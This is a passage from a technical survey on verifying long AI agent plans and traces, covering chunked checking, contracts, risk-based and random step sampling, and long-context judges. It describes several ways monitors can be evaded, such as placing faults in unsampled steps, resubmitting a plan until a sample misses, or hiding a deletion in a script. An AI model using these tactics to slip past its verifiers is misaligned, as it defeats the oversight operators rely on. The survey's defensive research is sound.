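Carried state is the set of facts that one chunk's check passes to the next. Let C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ be the chunks and s₀ the state before the plan starts, with nothing spent, no tests passed and no access open. Each check takes a chunk and the previous state and returns a verdict v and a new state:

(vᵢ, sᵢ) = check(Cᵢ, sᵢ₋₁)

For the migration, the state needs only three entries.

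| | Steps 1 to 40 | Steps 41 to 80 | Steps 81 to 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in this chunk | $180 | $180 | $240 |
| Running total | $180 | $360 | $600 |
| Restore tests passed so far | None | None | None |
| Admin access open at the end | None | Granted at step 60 | Granted at step 60 |
| Verdict without carried state | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Verdict with carried state | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Fail on all three rules |

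The third check now finds every violation, because it starts with a record of the $360 already spent, the missing restore test and the open admin access. The input must also mark the third chunk as the last one, or the verifier would leave the admin rule undecided. Code can then safely combine the verdicts by failing the plan if any chunk fails, and passing it only if the checks cover the whole plan and every rule gets a "pass".

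When a rule is written in a formal language, checking a plan in chunks gives the same verdict as checking it without a break, as long as the monitor's state carries over from one chunk to the next. The monitor reads one step at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and the step it reads. In a 120-step plan, for example, code can save the state after step 40 and restore it before step 41 without changing the final verdict.

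A language-model judge offers no such guarantee, since it may overlook a fact or copy it wrongly. It helps to use the judge only for the work that requires reading. The judge can list each purchase with its step number and price, and ordinary code can add up the prices. If the judge misses one $60 purchase, the total is $540 and the plan still fails the spending rule, but if it misses two, the total drops to $480 and the plan passes.

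### Contracts between neighbouring parts

With carried state, the verifier has to check the chunks in order. Assume-guarantee contracts remove this restriction. Each part comes with a requirement P, which states what must be true when the part begins, and a guarantee Q, which states what will be true when it ends. The checker then establishes four things:

- the starting state satisfies P₁;
- if Pᵢ is true when part i begins, part i breaks no rule and Qᵢ is true when it ends;
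- each guarantee covers the next requirement, written Qᵢ ⇒ Pᵢ₊₁;
- the last guarantee satisfies every rule about the end of the plan.

Together these checks show that the whole plan obeys the rules, because each part ends in a state from which the next can safely begin. The checks of individual parts can run in any order or in parallel. If the agent rewrites one part but keeps its contract, the checker has to repeat only that part's check.

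In the migration, steps 81 to 120 are acceptable only if a restore test has already succeeded, earlier steps have spent at most $260, and no admin access is open when step 81 begins. Steps 41 to 80 end with no restore test, $360 spent and admin access still open, so all three violations appear as a mismatch between steps 80 and 81.

A chain of parts can go wrong when nobody checks the borders between them. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the son of an Italian navigator who explored the east coast of a certain continent for England. The question identified the continent through the birthplace of Ignacio Esparza. The agent split the question into four sub-tasks. The first correctly returned Guadalajara in Mexico. The second should have returned the navigator but returned the wrong man. The third asked who had explored the east coast of "the region in the result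 of subtask 2", although that result was a person, and the agent answered "James Cook".

All three answers passed their individual checks, since each was present, had the right type for its own sub-task and appeared in a retrieved text. Afoud and Wu propose, but have not yet built, an additional verifier that compares what one sub-task produces with what the next one requires. It would have rejected the chain at the third sub-task, because a person is not a region.

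### Plans built from verified parts

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence for contracts. The system verifies an agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. The agent writes the plan in a small formal language, as a diagram of states connected by tool calls. Conditions called guards determine which branch the agent takes, for example "if the customer booked within the last 24 hours". The agent can include sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation, that the system has verified in advance. Each sub-plan has a contract, and the checker treats the sub-plan as a single tool call that behaves as its contract states.

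At each state s, the checker keeps a formula Σ(s) that describes everything it knows about the plan's data at that point. This is carried state in a logical form. For a call to tool a under guard g, it has to prove

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ

where Pₐ is the tool's requirement. It also proves that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path to the end obeys the policy. One of the examples is a plan that cancels a reservation without first checking whether the customer has already flown. The checker rejects it and returns a diagnosis, and the agent has up to eight retries to repair the plan.

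He and colleagues compared the system with a version that had no sub-plans, so the agent had to write every procedure out in full. They used GPT-5.4-mini on 50 airline service tasks.

| | With sub-plans | Without sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Planning turns that produced a verified plan | 65 of 68 (96%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| Verified at the first attempt | 48.5% | 23.3% |
| Median plan size | 8 states | 11 states |

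The remaining failures also became easier to fix. Without sub-plans, the agent kept writing plans that broke the policy and had to be redesigned, whereas most failures with sub-plans were syntax errors.

This is good evidence that verified parts make it easier for an agent to write a verifiable plan. It is weaker evidence about long plans, because 11 states are far fewer than 120 steps and nothing here exceeded the checker's capacity. The two versions also had different numbers of planning turns, so they did not face exactly the same situations.

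A verified plan also doesn't guarantee a compliant run, because the agent doesn't always follow its plan. In another test on the same tasks, adding sub-plans raised the share of tasks the agent completed without a violation from 46% to 50% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32% to 38% with Gemini 3 Flash. Violations went from 10 to 12 with the first model and from 24 to 22 with the second. They fell to zero only with the addition of a monitor that checks each tool call against the same rules before the call runs.

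Someone also has to write the contracts. For each of the three benchmarks, He and colleagues spent a few hours turning the policy into 24 to 41 formulas with a language model's help, and they corrected some of the formulas while auditing the results. If a contract omits a fact, the check of the larger plan will miss it too. For example, if the contract for "copy one table" omits the $60 of storage that the procedure buys, the checker can approve ten copies without counting the $600.

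Dantas and colleagues list contracts between plan segments as a research direction for long plans, but they write that no one has yet demonstrated such compositional guarantees at scale.

### Long traces at several levels of detail

A trace rarely comes with contracts, so a verifier needs some other way to relate a step to distant evidence. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, built a system that finds the critical error in a failed run, meaning the earliest step whose correction could have turned the failure into a success. A language model first prepares three versions of every step:

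- a high-detail version with the original instruction, action, result and relevant reasoning;
- a medium-detail version that summarises the step's purpose, action and effect;
- a low-detail version that records only rough progress, important names and unresolved commitments.

When the system examines a step, it reads that step and the task instructions in high detail, the previous two steps in medium detail, and everything earlier in low detail. It reports an error only if it can quote both the mistaken statement and the instruction or earlier result that the statement contradicts.

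Qi and colleagues tested the system on 400 customer-service traces and 86 software traces. The software traces averaged about 120 steps, the same length as the migration plan. On average across the two sets, the system picked the exact critical step 38.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced the three levels with plain truncation, that rate fell to 17.6%.

That drop overstates the harm from truncation alone. A single prompt to the same model, with the same truncation and none of the system's other stages, scored 30.1%. The staged system evidently depends on its compressed history, and without that history it does worse than a simple prompt. The fairer comparison is therefore between the full system's 38.6% and the single prompt's 30.1%. On the software traces alone, the full system was right in 21 of 86 cases (24.4%), which is far too low for it to approve a deletion unaided.

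The same work shows why a failed chunk doesn't always mean a failed run. Annotators examined 50 failed traces and found 381 errors, of which 331 were not the critical error in their trace. The agent later repaired 205 of these (62%), and another 22 had no effect. A verifier that fails a trace whenever any chunk contains an error would therefore raise many alarms about problems the agent had already fixed. The carried state should include each open error so that a later check can close it. This suits a wrong table name that the agent later corrects, but not a deleted database. All 50 traces came from failed runs, so successful runs may have a different mix of errors.

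### Showing the verifier only what a step depends on

Distance matters less if each step lists the earlier steps it relies on. *Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for calculations in theoretical physics that keeps a ledger in which every assumption, derivation and computation is a separate entry with a list of the entries it depends on. A step verifier receives only one entry and the full text of its declared dependencies. It restates the claim, checks whether the dependencies support it, and tries to confirm the result by another method. The amount of text the verifier reads grows with the number of dependencies rather than the length of the ledger.

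This would work well for the deletion at step 95. The company could require every deletion to cite a successful restore test. The verifier would read step 95, find no such citation and fail the plan without searching the 94 steps before it.

It would work less well for the other two rules. The spending total depends on all ten purchases, and the agent might leave some out of its list. The missing revocation is harder still, because no step depends on an action missing from the plan. Morgensztern and colleagues deal with such gaps by having a second verifier review the entire ledger before the system releases an answer. It traces the argument from the answer back to the original problem and looks for missing steps. Any later change to the solution cancels the verifier's approval.

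A ledger can also outgrow the second verifier's context window, which brings back the original problem. The main solver decides which individual steps to submit, so the step verifier may not see all of them. Morgensztern and colleagues found the system more reliable than ordinary chat interfaces, but they give no error rates and state that its approval is not a formal proof.

### False alarms, lost facts and extra calls

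Each additional check is another chance to be wrong. If a verifier wrongly fails a sound chunk with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k chunks is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the verifier wrongly flags 2% of sound chunks, the chance of at least one false alarm on a sound plan is 6% for the three chunks of the migration and 33% for 20 chunks. For the 352 segments that a 512-token classifier would need, it is 99.9%, so almost every sound plan would raise an alarm. To keep the total at 2% over 20 chunks, the verifier could be wrong on only about 0.1% of sound chunks. These figures assume that mistakes are independent. Mistakes on similar chunks probably aren't, which makes the total lower, but the same harmless phrase can then trigger an alarm in every chunk.

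One remedy is to check any failed chunk a second time. If the second check is independent and also wrongly fails 2% of sound chunks, both checks will fail a sound chunk only 0.04% of the time, which gives about a 0.8% chance of a false alarm over 20 chunks. But if each check catches 90% of real faults, requiring both to fail a chunk lowers the share caught to 81%. Taking a majority vote across different chunks is much worse, because the other chunks would always outvote the one containing a single deletion.

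The second problem is lost information. A summary such as "backup taken, customer tables copied, purchases within budget" is accurate after step 40 but omits the $180 that the next check needs. Named fields prevent this for rules that the company knows in advance, but not for a plain-language rule that depends on a fact nobody expected to need. Suppose step 12 records that certain customers have refused to have their data stored abroad, and step 88 copies all customers' data to a foreign server. A verifier whose notes cover only spending, tests and permissions will pass both steps. Letting the verifier look up the original text of earlier steps reduces this risk if something prompts it to do so.

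Chunking also requires more calls, but it doesn't always cost more. The migration plan's 180,000 tokens cost $1.80 to read at OpenAI's ordinary rate, and splitting the plan into three chunks adds only a little for repeating the rules. Splitting can be cheaper for longer plans because it avoids OpenAI's doubled rate for long prompts. A 600,000-token plan would cost $12 to read in one piece and $6 in three.

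Checking every step separately costs more, but compressing the history keeps the increase moderate. If a 30-token line replaces each earlier step, checking all 120 steps takes about 400,000 tokens, or $4, compared with $109 for rereading the full record each time. The company would also have to pay for writing the short versions. Delay may be a bigger problem than money, because checks that rely on carried state have to run one after another.

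In He and colleagues' experiments, the cost depended on how often the agent had to replan. Airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents each, compared with 3.1 cents for an agent with no checks, because the system replanned after every customer message. But a plan can save enough money by preventing wasted steps to cover the cost of verifying it. On longer tasks that needed only one plan, the system cost 43 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 97 cents for the unchecked agent.

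### Checking each stretch before it runs

A company can also split the work over time. The verifier checks steps 1 to 40, the agent runs them, then the verifier checks steps 41 to 80, and so on. The agent never runs an unchecked step. Each check can use actual results from the previous batch, such as prices or the outcome of a restore test, instead of the predictions in a plan written in advance.

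The drawback is that the agent may carry out the safe first part of a plan when there is no safe way to finish it. In the migration, the first two stretches pass, and the agent runs 80 steps before the verifier rejects the third. The agent could still add a restore test and revoke its access. But if the migration needs all ten purchases, no continuation can finish the job within $500. The company has spent $360 on a migration it cannot complete, and its records are spread over two databases. Checking the whole plan would have revealed this before the first purchase.

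He and colleagues argue for verifying a plan in advance because monitors that check one action at a time offer no verified way to recover after blocking an action, and earlier actions may have left the agent in a state from which it cannot recover. Their system also checks for required follow-up actions. For example, one of their benchmarks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and the checker confirms that every successful path through the plan does so. A monitor cannot confirm this if it judges each write by what came before.

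A company that checks in stretches can limit the damage by requiring each stretch to end in a state where stopping is acceptable, with the old database intact, no temporary access open and a tested way to undo the work. The migration's second stretch would fail because of the access granted at step 60. The company can also ask for a rough outline of the remaining steps and their costs before the first stretch begins. An outline showing ten purchases of $60 would be enough to reject the plan.

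### When the budget is the limit

Chunking solves the problem of a small context window, but it doesn't add to a fixed verification budget. If the company will pay for only 120,000 tokens of checking in total, three equal shares of 40,000 cover about 26 of the 40 steps in each chunk, which leaves the end of every chunk unverified instead of only the end of the plan.

Afoud and Wu saw a similar effect in agents that divided their own work. Their agent normally had 12 steps to answer a question. When it split the question into four sub-tasks, each had three steps, just enough to search, read one result and answer. If the first search failed, the agent had no steps left to try another. Runs that split the question this way answered 1 of 12 correctly, while runs that treated it as a single task answered 12 of 15 correctly.

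This was a small pilot with five questions and one small language model, and some runs were exact repeats, so the size of the gap means little. Errors that passed from one sub-task to the next also hurt the planned runs. And the budget was for doing the work, not verifying it. Still, the arithmetic is the same for a verifier, and a shared budget avoids part of the problem. If the first chunk is a series of nearly identical copying steps that needs little checking, the verifier can use the rest of the budget on the chunk with the deletion.

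## The case for choosing which steps to check

Suppose the company will pay to check only 80 of the migration's 120 steps. The argument for choosing which 80 is that a limited budget should go to the steps where a fault would do the most harm, or to steps selected so that no fault is sure to be missed. The company doesn't have to check steps 1 to 80, since coming first in the plan doesn't make a step dangerous or likely to be faulty.

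A company can choose which steps to check by risk or at random. Choosing by risk works only if the company can recognise dangerous steps before checking them closely, while random selection requires the agent to be unable to predict which steps the verifier will read.

### Marking the dangerous steps

A risk-based check starts with a low-compute scan of the entire plan. The scan marks every step that deletes data, spends money, changes permissions or sends information outside the company. It also marks the steps that could justify or undo these actions, such as restore tests and revocations. The verifier, which uses more compute, then reads only the marked steps. If the plan is a list of structured tool calls, ordinary code can mark the steps using the tools' names and parameters.

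In the migration, the pass marks 12 steps: the ten purchases, the grant at step 60 and the deletion at step 95. Together they contain 18,000 tokens, a tenth of the plan. The purchases total $600, no revocation follows the grant, and no restore test comes before the deletion. The verifier can therefore fail the plan on all three rules, whereas checking the first 80 steps leaves all three undecided.

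Checking selected steps works only if the marking pass selects the right ones. If it misses a restore test because the step is listed as "load backup into staging", the verifier rejects a sound plan and someone will probably complain. If it misses a deletion inside a script called "cleanup.sh", the verifier never reads that step and may approve the plan. A safer marking pass also marks any step whose effects it cannot determine, though this gives the verifier more steps to read. Claude Code's auto mode similarly lets file searches skip its classifier but sends shell commands to it.

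Dantas and colleagues propose partial verification for long plans. They expect many plans to contain a few critical stretches, such as logins, chains of file deletions and payments, surrounded by harmless steps. A program would tag the risky types of action, and a formal verifier would check only those stretches. They write that nobody has yet demonstrated this at scale.

Another proposal is to adapt abstraction refinement, an established technique in model checking. The checker starts with a simplified model of the plan that leaves out low-risk steps such as read-only queries. If it finds a violation in this model, it uses the details to check whether the violation could really happen. If it couldn't, the violation is spurious, and the checker adds the missing detail to the model and tries again.

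For the migration, the simplified model might include the deletion at step 95 but none of the copying steps. The checker would report a deletion without a restore test, then look for a test among the steps it had left out. If it found one, the alarm would be false. Confirming the alarm would require looking at all 94 earlier steps, but only to see whether each one tests a restore.

The simplification is safe only if the omitted steps are harmless. A web request that looks like a read-only query may still send customer data to an outside server by including the data in the URL.

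### Skipping steps that only gather information

In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) tested a form of selective checking during an agent's run. Their agent writes up to five actions at a time and predicts the result of each. After each action, a verifier compares the prediction with what happened. If they match, the agent continues. Otherwise it discards the remaining actions and plans again.

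The agent makes no prediction for actions that only gather information, such as looking inside a drawer, and the verifier skips them. It skipped an average of 64% of actions in text environments and 59% in environments with images. The agent also discards any later action in the batch that does more than gather information, because it planned that action without the new information.

The agent completed 127 of 134 simulated household tasks with or without skipping, but skipping reduced its price-weighted token use from 3.96 million to 2.45 million. Without any predictions or checks, it completed 121 tasks.

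Zhu and colleagues do not count the errors the verifier missed by skipping steps. The unchanged success rate suggests that these errors rarely mattered, at least in this setting. Among the steps it checked in an environment with images, the verifier correctly judged 202 of 232 failed actions but only 44 of 68 successful ones.

They also let the agent decide which actions to skip. In a sample of 400 actions, its choices matched the fixed rules with precision and recall above 99%. This is encouraging for marking steps with little effort. But the agent had a small set of household commands and no reason to hide anything, so a company shouldn't let an agent exempt its own steps from a safety check.

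The researchers also skipped checks on actions whose results were hard to predict, rather than on actions that were low-risk. In a simulated kitchen, the unchecked actions gather information and happen to be harmless. Reading a customer table also gathers information, but it can expose private data. And because these checks run after each action, they cannot undo a deletion.

### Selecting screenshots

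Verifiers of computer-using agents, which operate software by clicking and typing, have to select evidence in much the same way, because the trace of a long run can contain hundreds of screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to handle them. The evaluator for WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, gives a model all the screenshots, or only the last ones if there are too many. WebJudge rates every screenshot for relevance and passes on the highest-rated ones. The paper's own Universal Verifier rates every screenshot against every criterion for success, then examines the top few for each criterion.

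In a set of 140 runs, the WebVoyager evaluator accepted 10% of the failed runs, WebJudge accepted 7%, and the Universal Verifier accepted 1%, all using GPT-5.2. In a second set of 106 runs, they accepted 28%, 26%, and 8% of the failed runs, respectively. The Universal Verifier also rejected almost a third of the successful runs in each set.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the advantage to how their verifier scores screenshots. But they report that better scoring criteria alone produced roughly half the improvement during development, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

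Selecting evidence separately for each rule would suit the migration, since evidence about spending would not take space from evidence about restore tests. But capping the number of steps per rule could still hide a violation. If the verifier kept only the five most relevant steps for the spending rule, it would see $300 of purchases and find nothing wrong. Selection by rule also misses harm that no rule covers, which is why the Universal Verifier makes a separate pass for unrequested side effects, such as an added warranty.

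A verifier can also choose its evidence as it goes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one that starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the run, looks at earlier screenshots if these are not enough, and finally queries the system directly. This order suits a goal such as "the new database works", which the final screenshot may confirm. It is risky for a prohibition, because the verifier could stop after seeing a working database in the final screenshot and miss that the agent had deleted the only backup earlier in the run.

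*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that works through a list of requirements and picks the next file or screenshot to inspect according to what is still unresolved. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and never marks one as met on the agent's claim of success alone. On recorded runs, it agreed with the reference labels 87.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best competing judge. With matched budgets, its lead shrank from 3.5 points to 1.6, but it still led by 4.2 points on a harder subset. The result on the harder subset is better evidence that choosing what to look at helps.

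When the evidence doesn't settle a live run, this verifier abstains, which it did in 18 to 30% of runs, depending on the environment. For a recording in the same position, it uses a quick judgement that a model made before the investigation began, as it did for 23% of the recordings from one benchmark. For the migration, such a fallback could turn an "inconclusive" into a "pass".

### Choosing steps at random

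Random choice needs no theory of which steps are dangerous. Let n be the number of steps in the plan, m the number of faulty steps and k the number that the verifier checks. The chance of selecting at least one faulty step is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections that contain no faulty step.

If a verifier checks 80 randomly chosen steps of a 120-step plan with four faulty steps, it has a 98.9% chance of checking at least one faulty step, wherever the faults are. If it checks the first 80 steps instead, it will miss all four faults when they are in the last 40.

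| Steps checked out of 120 | 1 faulty step | 2 faulty steps | 4 faulty steps | 10 faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.7% | 30.7% | 52.3% | 85.1% |
| 40 | 33.3% | 55.7% | 80.7% | 98.6% |
| 80 | 66.7% | 89.1% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

Random checks are therefore good at finding repeated faults and much weaker against a single one.

These figures assume that the verifier draws the sample after the agent has fixed the plan. If the agent knows in advance which steps will be checked, it can put the faulty steps elsewhere. The figures also assume that a fault is visible in a single step and that the verifier recognises it.

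None of the migration's three faults is visible in a single step, but a random sample can give an estimate of the spending. A random sample of 80 steps would contain $400 of purchases on average, which scales up to $600 for the whole plan. This estimate would typically be off by about $130 in either direction, so it would justify adding up every purchase but would not prove a violation.

### Fixing the plan before drawing the sample

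The clearest account of how to sample safely comes from work on a different problem, checking which language model a provider ran. A customer who pays for one model cannot easily tell whether the provider used a cheaper one instead. The provider can prove its computation cryptographically, but proving all of it takes a lot of computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) have the provider prove a randomly chosen part.

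Their system divides the computation into chunks. The provider first publishes short codes that prevent it from later changing the values at any boundary between chunks. The system draws the sample only after the codes are published. The provider must then prove the sampled chunks, as well as the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the customer's prompt and the answer.

Before looking at any proof, the verifier works out the list of chunks from its own copy of the model's configuration and confirms that they partition the whole computation. It then derives the sample itself and accepts only proofs of exactly the sampled chunks.

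The check for completeness matters because a sample can only find faults in the list it comes from. Suppose the migration agent submits a list of 119 steps that leaves out step 95. Whether the verifier checked 80 of them at random or all 119, it could not find the deletion. The formula would still give a reassuring figure, but that figure is valid only if n counts every step. The company therefore has to take the list from the file that the executor will run, and the executor has to refuse any step outside it.

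Sealing also fails if the provider can keep changing its sealed values until the sample misses the false chunks. Lim and Yong show that a provider can do this when it can predict the sample from those values. On a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. They propose accepting only one sealed version per request and drawing the sample with a random value that the provider cannot know beforehand.

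An agent that can resubmit its plan has a similar opportunity. If a new sample of 80 steps is checked each time, a plan with four faulty steps passes after about 90 attempts on average, and a plan with one faulty step passes after about three. The company can prevent this by limiting resubmissions or by requiring a full check of any plan that has already failed.

The experiments also show how easily a small random sample can miss a fault. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the provider proved three random chunks out of 161 candidates, so a single false chunk had a 1.9% chance of being selected. Raising that chance to 50% would take 37 independent audits of the same fault. Such audits may deter a provider that cheats every day, but the migration agent could do its damage by deleting the database once.

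Sampling also gave fairly little coverage for the time it took. On a smaller model, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them. Five of the seven were chosen at random from 45 candidates, so a single false chunk among those candidates had only an 11% chance of being selected.

In this system, checking a false chunk alone is enough to expose it, because its sealed output doesn't follow from its sealed input. A company could give the spending rule the same property by requiring every step to state the running total before and after it. Code would check that each step's starting total matches the previous step's ending total. In the migration, the correct final total would be $600, which breaks the rule. To hide the overspending, the agent would have to write at least one step whose figures don't add up, and a random check of 80 steps would include that step with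 probability 2/3.

### Combining the two methods

A company can test its marking with a random sample. In the migration, the verifier reads the 12 marked steps and uses the rest of its budget to read 68 of the other 108, chosen at random. If the marking had missed three dangerous steps, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The company would then know that its marking was unreliable and could stop the plan.

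If the pass had missed only one dangerous step, the chance of catching it would be 63%, which is too low when that step deletes a database. The executor can guard against this by running every unmarked step under a login that has no permission to delete, spend or grant access. A deletion hidden in "cleanup.sh" would then fail, even if the verifier had never read the script.

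## Whether a verifier that holds the whole trace checks all of it

The company could avoid leaving the end of the migration plan unread by using GPT-6 Astra as its verifier, since the whole plan fits in that model's context window.

### The argument for a longer window

A longer window would have advantages beyond covering the last 40 steps. Chunking depends on notes that someone has to design in advance, and selective checking depends on marking the right steps. A judge that holds the whole plan needs neither. Its input includes all the purchases, the grant of access and the end of the plan, so it could connect facts that nobody expected to matter, such as the customers' refusals at step 12 and the foreign copy at step 88 in the earlier example. A single reading also takes little compute.

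All of this assumes that a model checks everything it receives. Researchers have tested this by giving language models traces with known errors and asking them to find the errors.

### TRAIL and the models of 2025

For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces from two kinds of agent. One kind answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research, and the other fixed software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. Four annotators read the traces one logged call at a time and recorded 841 errors, each with a location and a category such as "goal deviation" or "formatting error". A judge received the raw log and had to find the same errors.

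The coding logs averaged about 617,000 tokens by GPT-4.1's tokenizer, and the longest web log had 7.5 million. The logs were long because their entries were long. A coding log averaged only about 33 logged calls, at roughly 19,000 tokens each, compared with 1,500 tokens per step in the migration plan.

Three of the eight models (o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had context windows too small for the coding logs, so Deshpande and colleagues entered "CLE", meaning insufficient context length, instead of a score. Like an explicit refusal, this is more informative than a score for the part that fits. But the same three models do have scores for the web logs, which averaged 263,000 tokens by Claude's tokenizer, well over Claude's limit of 200,000. Some logs in both sets also exceed a million tokens, so some scores cannot be based on a full reading of every log.

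The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a joint accuracy of 18% on the web logs and 5% on the coding logs. Joint accuracy requires both the right location and the right category. Finding the location matters more for a verifier, and Gemini's location accuracy was higher, at 55% on the web logs and 24% on the coding logs.

A large context window was not enough for a good score. GPT-4.1 could take a million tokens but scored 11% for locating errors in the web logs. The o3 model, which has a smaller window, scored 54% at high reasoning effort and 33% when Deshpande and colleagues reduced the effort to low. The logs and the window were the same in both settings, so the errors o3 located only at high effort were also in its input at low effort.

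Accuracy at locating errors fell as the logs grew longer, with a Pearson correlation of −0.379. In a simple linear model, length would account for about 14% of the variation. Some of that is probably not due to length, because the coding logs were longer than the web logs but also different in kind, with about eight errors each compared with five. All eight models are well over a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current flagship models can do.

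### Longer traces in the 2026 studies

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had human experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 traces as correct, neutral or incorrect. They then gave 20 language models the complete traces and asked them to label every step in the same way. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking mode on, agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of traces, it correctly identified the first error or correctly found no error.

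Accuracy per step was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower on the longest quarter of traces in each of the benchmark's four sets, and accuracy at finding the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Truncation is an unlikely explanation because these traces are short. In the set based on HotpotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia searches, only 7% of traces have eight or more steps, so even the longest quarter includes traces with fewer than eight.

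Length may not be the only cause here either. In three of the four sets, failed runs are longer than successful ones, so a long trace is more likely to contain an error. The judges also tended to label too many steps as correct. This does no harm on a short, successful run, but it leads to a wrong answer whenever there is an error to find. It is also worrying in a verifier, because a step that the judge has barely considered is likely to pass.

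Gemini's thinking mode was a partial exception. Fan and colleagues describe it as relatively stable on long traces, whereas the same model without thinking got substantially worse. Even the most robust model in their reported range, however, lost more than 10 points in finding first errors. The Gemini result still agrees with the o3 result in TRAIL. How much a model reasons about a trace affects what it finds there, and a larger context window doesn't provide that reasoning.

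*StepShield* also reports a decline with length, although the cause is probably different. A GPT-4.1-mini judge examined each action before it ran, without seeing later steps. Of the violations the judge detected, it flagged 71% at the violation itself or within the next three steps in runs of 3 to 8 steps, 59% in runs of 9 to 14, and 47% in runs of 15 to 20.

In the benchmark's standard configuration, however, the judge sees only the current step and the five before it. If the length test used this configuration, as the matching overall scores suggest, the judge never held the whole trace, and its input hardly grew as runs got longer. False alarms are a better explanation. Only the judge's first flag counts, and it earns no credit if it comes before the violation. On this set, the judge flagged 36% of the runs that contained no violation. A longer run gives it more harmless steps to flag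 by mistake before it reaches the violation. This could also explain why it scored 0.68 on violations in the first quarter of a run and 0.49 on those in the last quarter.

*StepShield* also includes a more direct test, in which the amount of history varied.

| What the judge saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Current step only | 0.52 |
| Three preceding steps | 0.56 |
| Five preceding steps | 0.59 |
| All preceding steps | 0.55 |

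The full history did slightly worse than five steps, but with about 390 detected violations in each setting, the four-point difference could easily be chance. The judge also did fairly well with no history, which suggests that many of these violations are visible in the action itself. These results suggest that extra history helps little when a rule doesn't depend on it. The migration's restore rule is different because it can depend on a test many steps earlier.

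### Finding the right region but the wrong step

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on longer traces, using Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. As in the work of Qi and colleagues, the judge has to find the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. The researchers compared several ways of presenting the trace, including their own system, DeFA.

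DeFA first identifies which steps depend on earlier ones, such as a calculation that uses a figure from an earlier search. It splits a long trace into segments and examines each one in full, alongside summaries of the others. It then lists suspicious steps, finds where each problem came from and what it affected, and picks the decisive error from the shortlist that results.

The table shows accuracy in percent with the model GLM-5.2. The last column gives results on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers deliberately inserted the errors.

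| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace in one prompt | 17.9 | 68.5 | 69.7 |
| One step at a time | 27.2 | 60.9 | 69.0 |
| Binary search | 31.5 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 71.7 | 80.3 |

A judge that received the whole trace named the exact step of the decisive error in only 18% of cases. The results were similar with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (15%) and Qwen3.8-Max (16%). But the judge came within three steps of the error in 61 to 73% of cases, depending on the model, which is about as often as DeFA did. So it usually found the right part of the trace, although three steps in either direction can cover much of a short run. This would be accurate enough if a person then read that part of the plan, but not for a program that blocks one particular step.

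With the same model and the same single prompt, accuracy was 18% on one benchmark and 70% on the other, so none of these percentages should be treated as a general error rate. The traces in Who&When Pro appear to be shorter, and an error someone inserted may stand out more than one an agent made itself.

On Who&When, DeFA found the exact step in 45.8% of traces with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of traces with 33 to 130 steps, a group that includes traces as long as the migration. Both groups are small, since the whole benchmark has only 184 traces, but every other method did worse than DeFA in both.

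When Deng and colleagues had DeFA process each trace whole instead of splitting it into segments, its accuracy fell from 52.7% to 44.6%. The decisive error reached the final shortlist in 75.0% of traces instead of 83.2%, a net loss of about 15 traces. The model had received the faulty step in those traces too, but didn't pick it out as a candidate. Splitting a trace also means more calls to the model, so the benefit may come as much from the extra work on each step as from the shorter input. Either way, the result is a reason to consider splitting even a plan that fits in the context window.

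### Evidence against a steady decline

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, trained a judge for the same task, and on one of the two parts of Who&When its performance did not clearly decline as traces got longer. The judge proposes the decisive error, three evaluators with different instructions review the proposal, and the researchers train the judge on the evaluators' comments. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so even a small judge can apparently learn to handle longer traces.

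The test set was probably too small to reveal a moderate trend. All the accuracy figures for this part of the benchmark are multiples of 1/42, which implies 42 test traces, or about ten in each of the four length groups. On the other part of the benchmark, competing methods did get worse as traces grew longer, while the trained judge kept its lead.

The study also gives some support to reading the whole trace at once. With a plain prompt and no extra training, Qwen2.5-7B found the exact step in 19% of cases when it received the full trace, and in 2% when it received one step at a time and had to decide when to stop. GPT-4o did better one step at a time (19% compared with 12%), as did all three models in the comparison by Deng and colleagues. Small models may stop too early when they see only the beginning, while stronger models seem to benefit from having to consider each step in turn.

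### Where the errors fall

How many errors a judge misses when it loses track of later steps depends on where the errors occur, and in AgentProcessBench the position of the first error varies by task. In the HotpotQA and GAIA traces, a large share of first errors come at step 1, often because the agent writes an invalid tool call or has no workable search strategy. In τ²-Bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, first errors tend to come later. The agent starts well, then breaks a policy or misunderstands a new request from the customer.

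The migration is more like the customer-service tasks, because the agent works under written rules and can do every early step correctly before breaking a rule later. For plans like this, a verifier that reads to the end has an advantage over one that stops at step 80, even if it reads the end less reliably.

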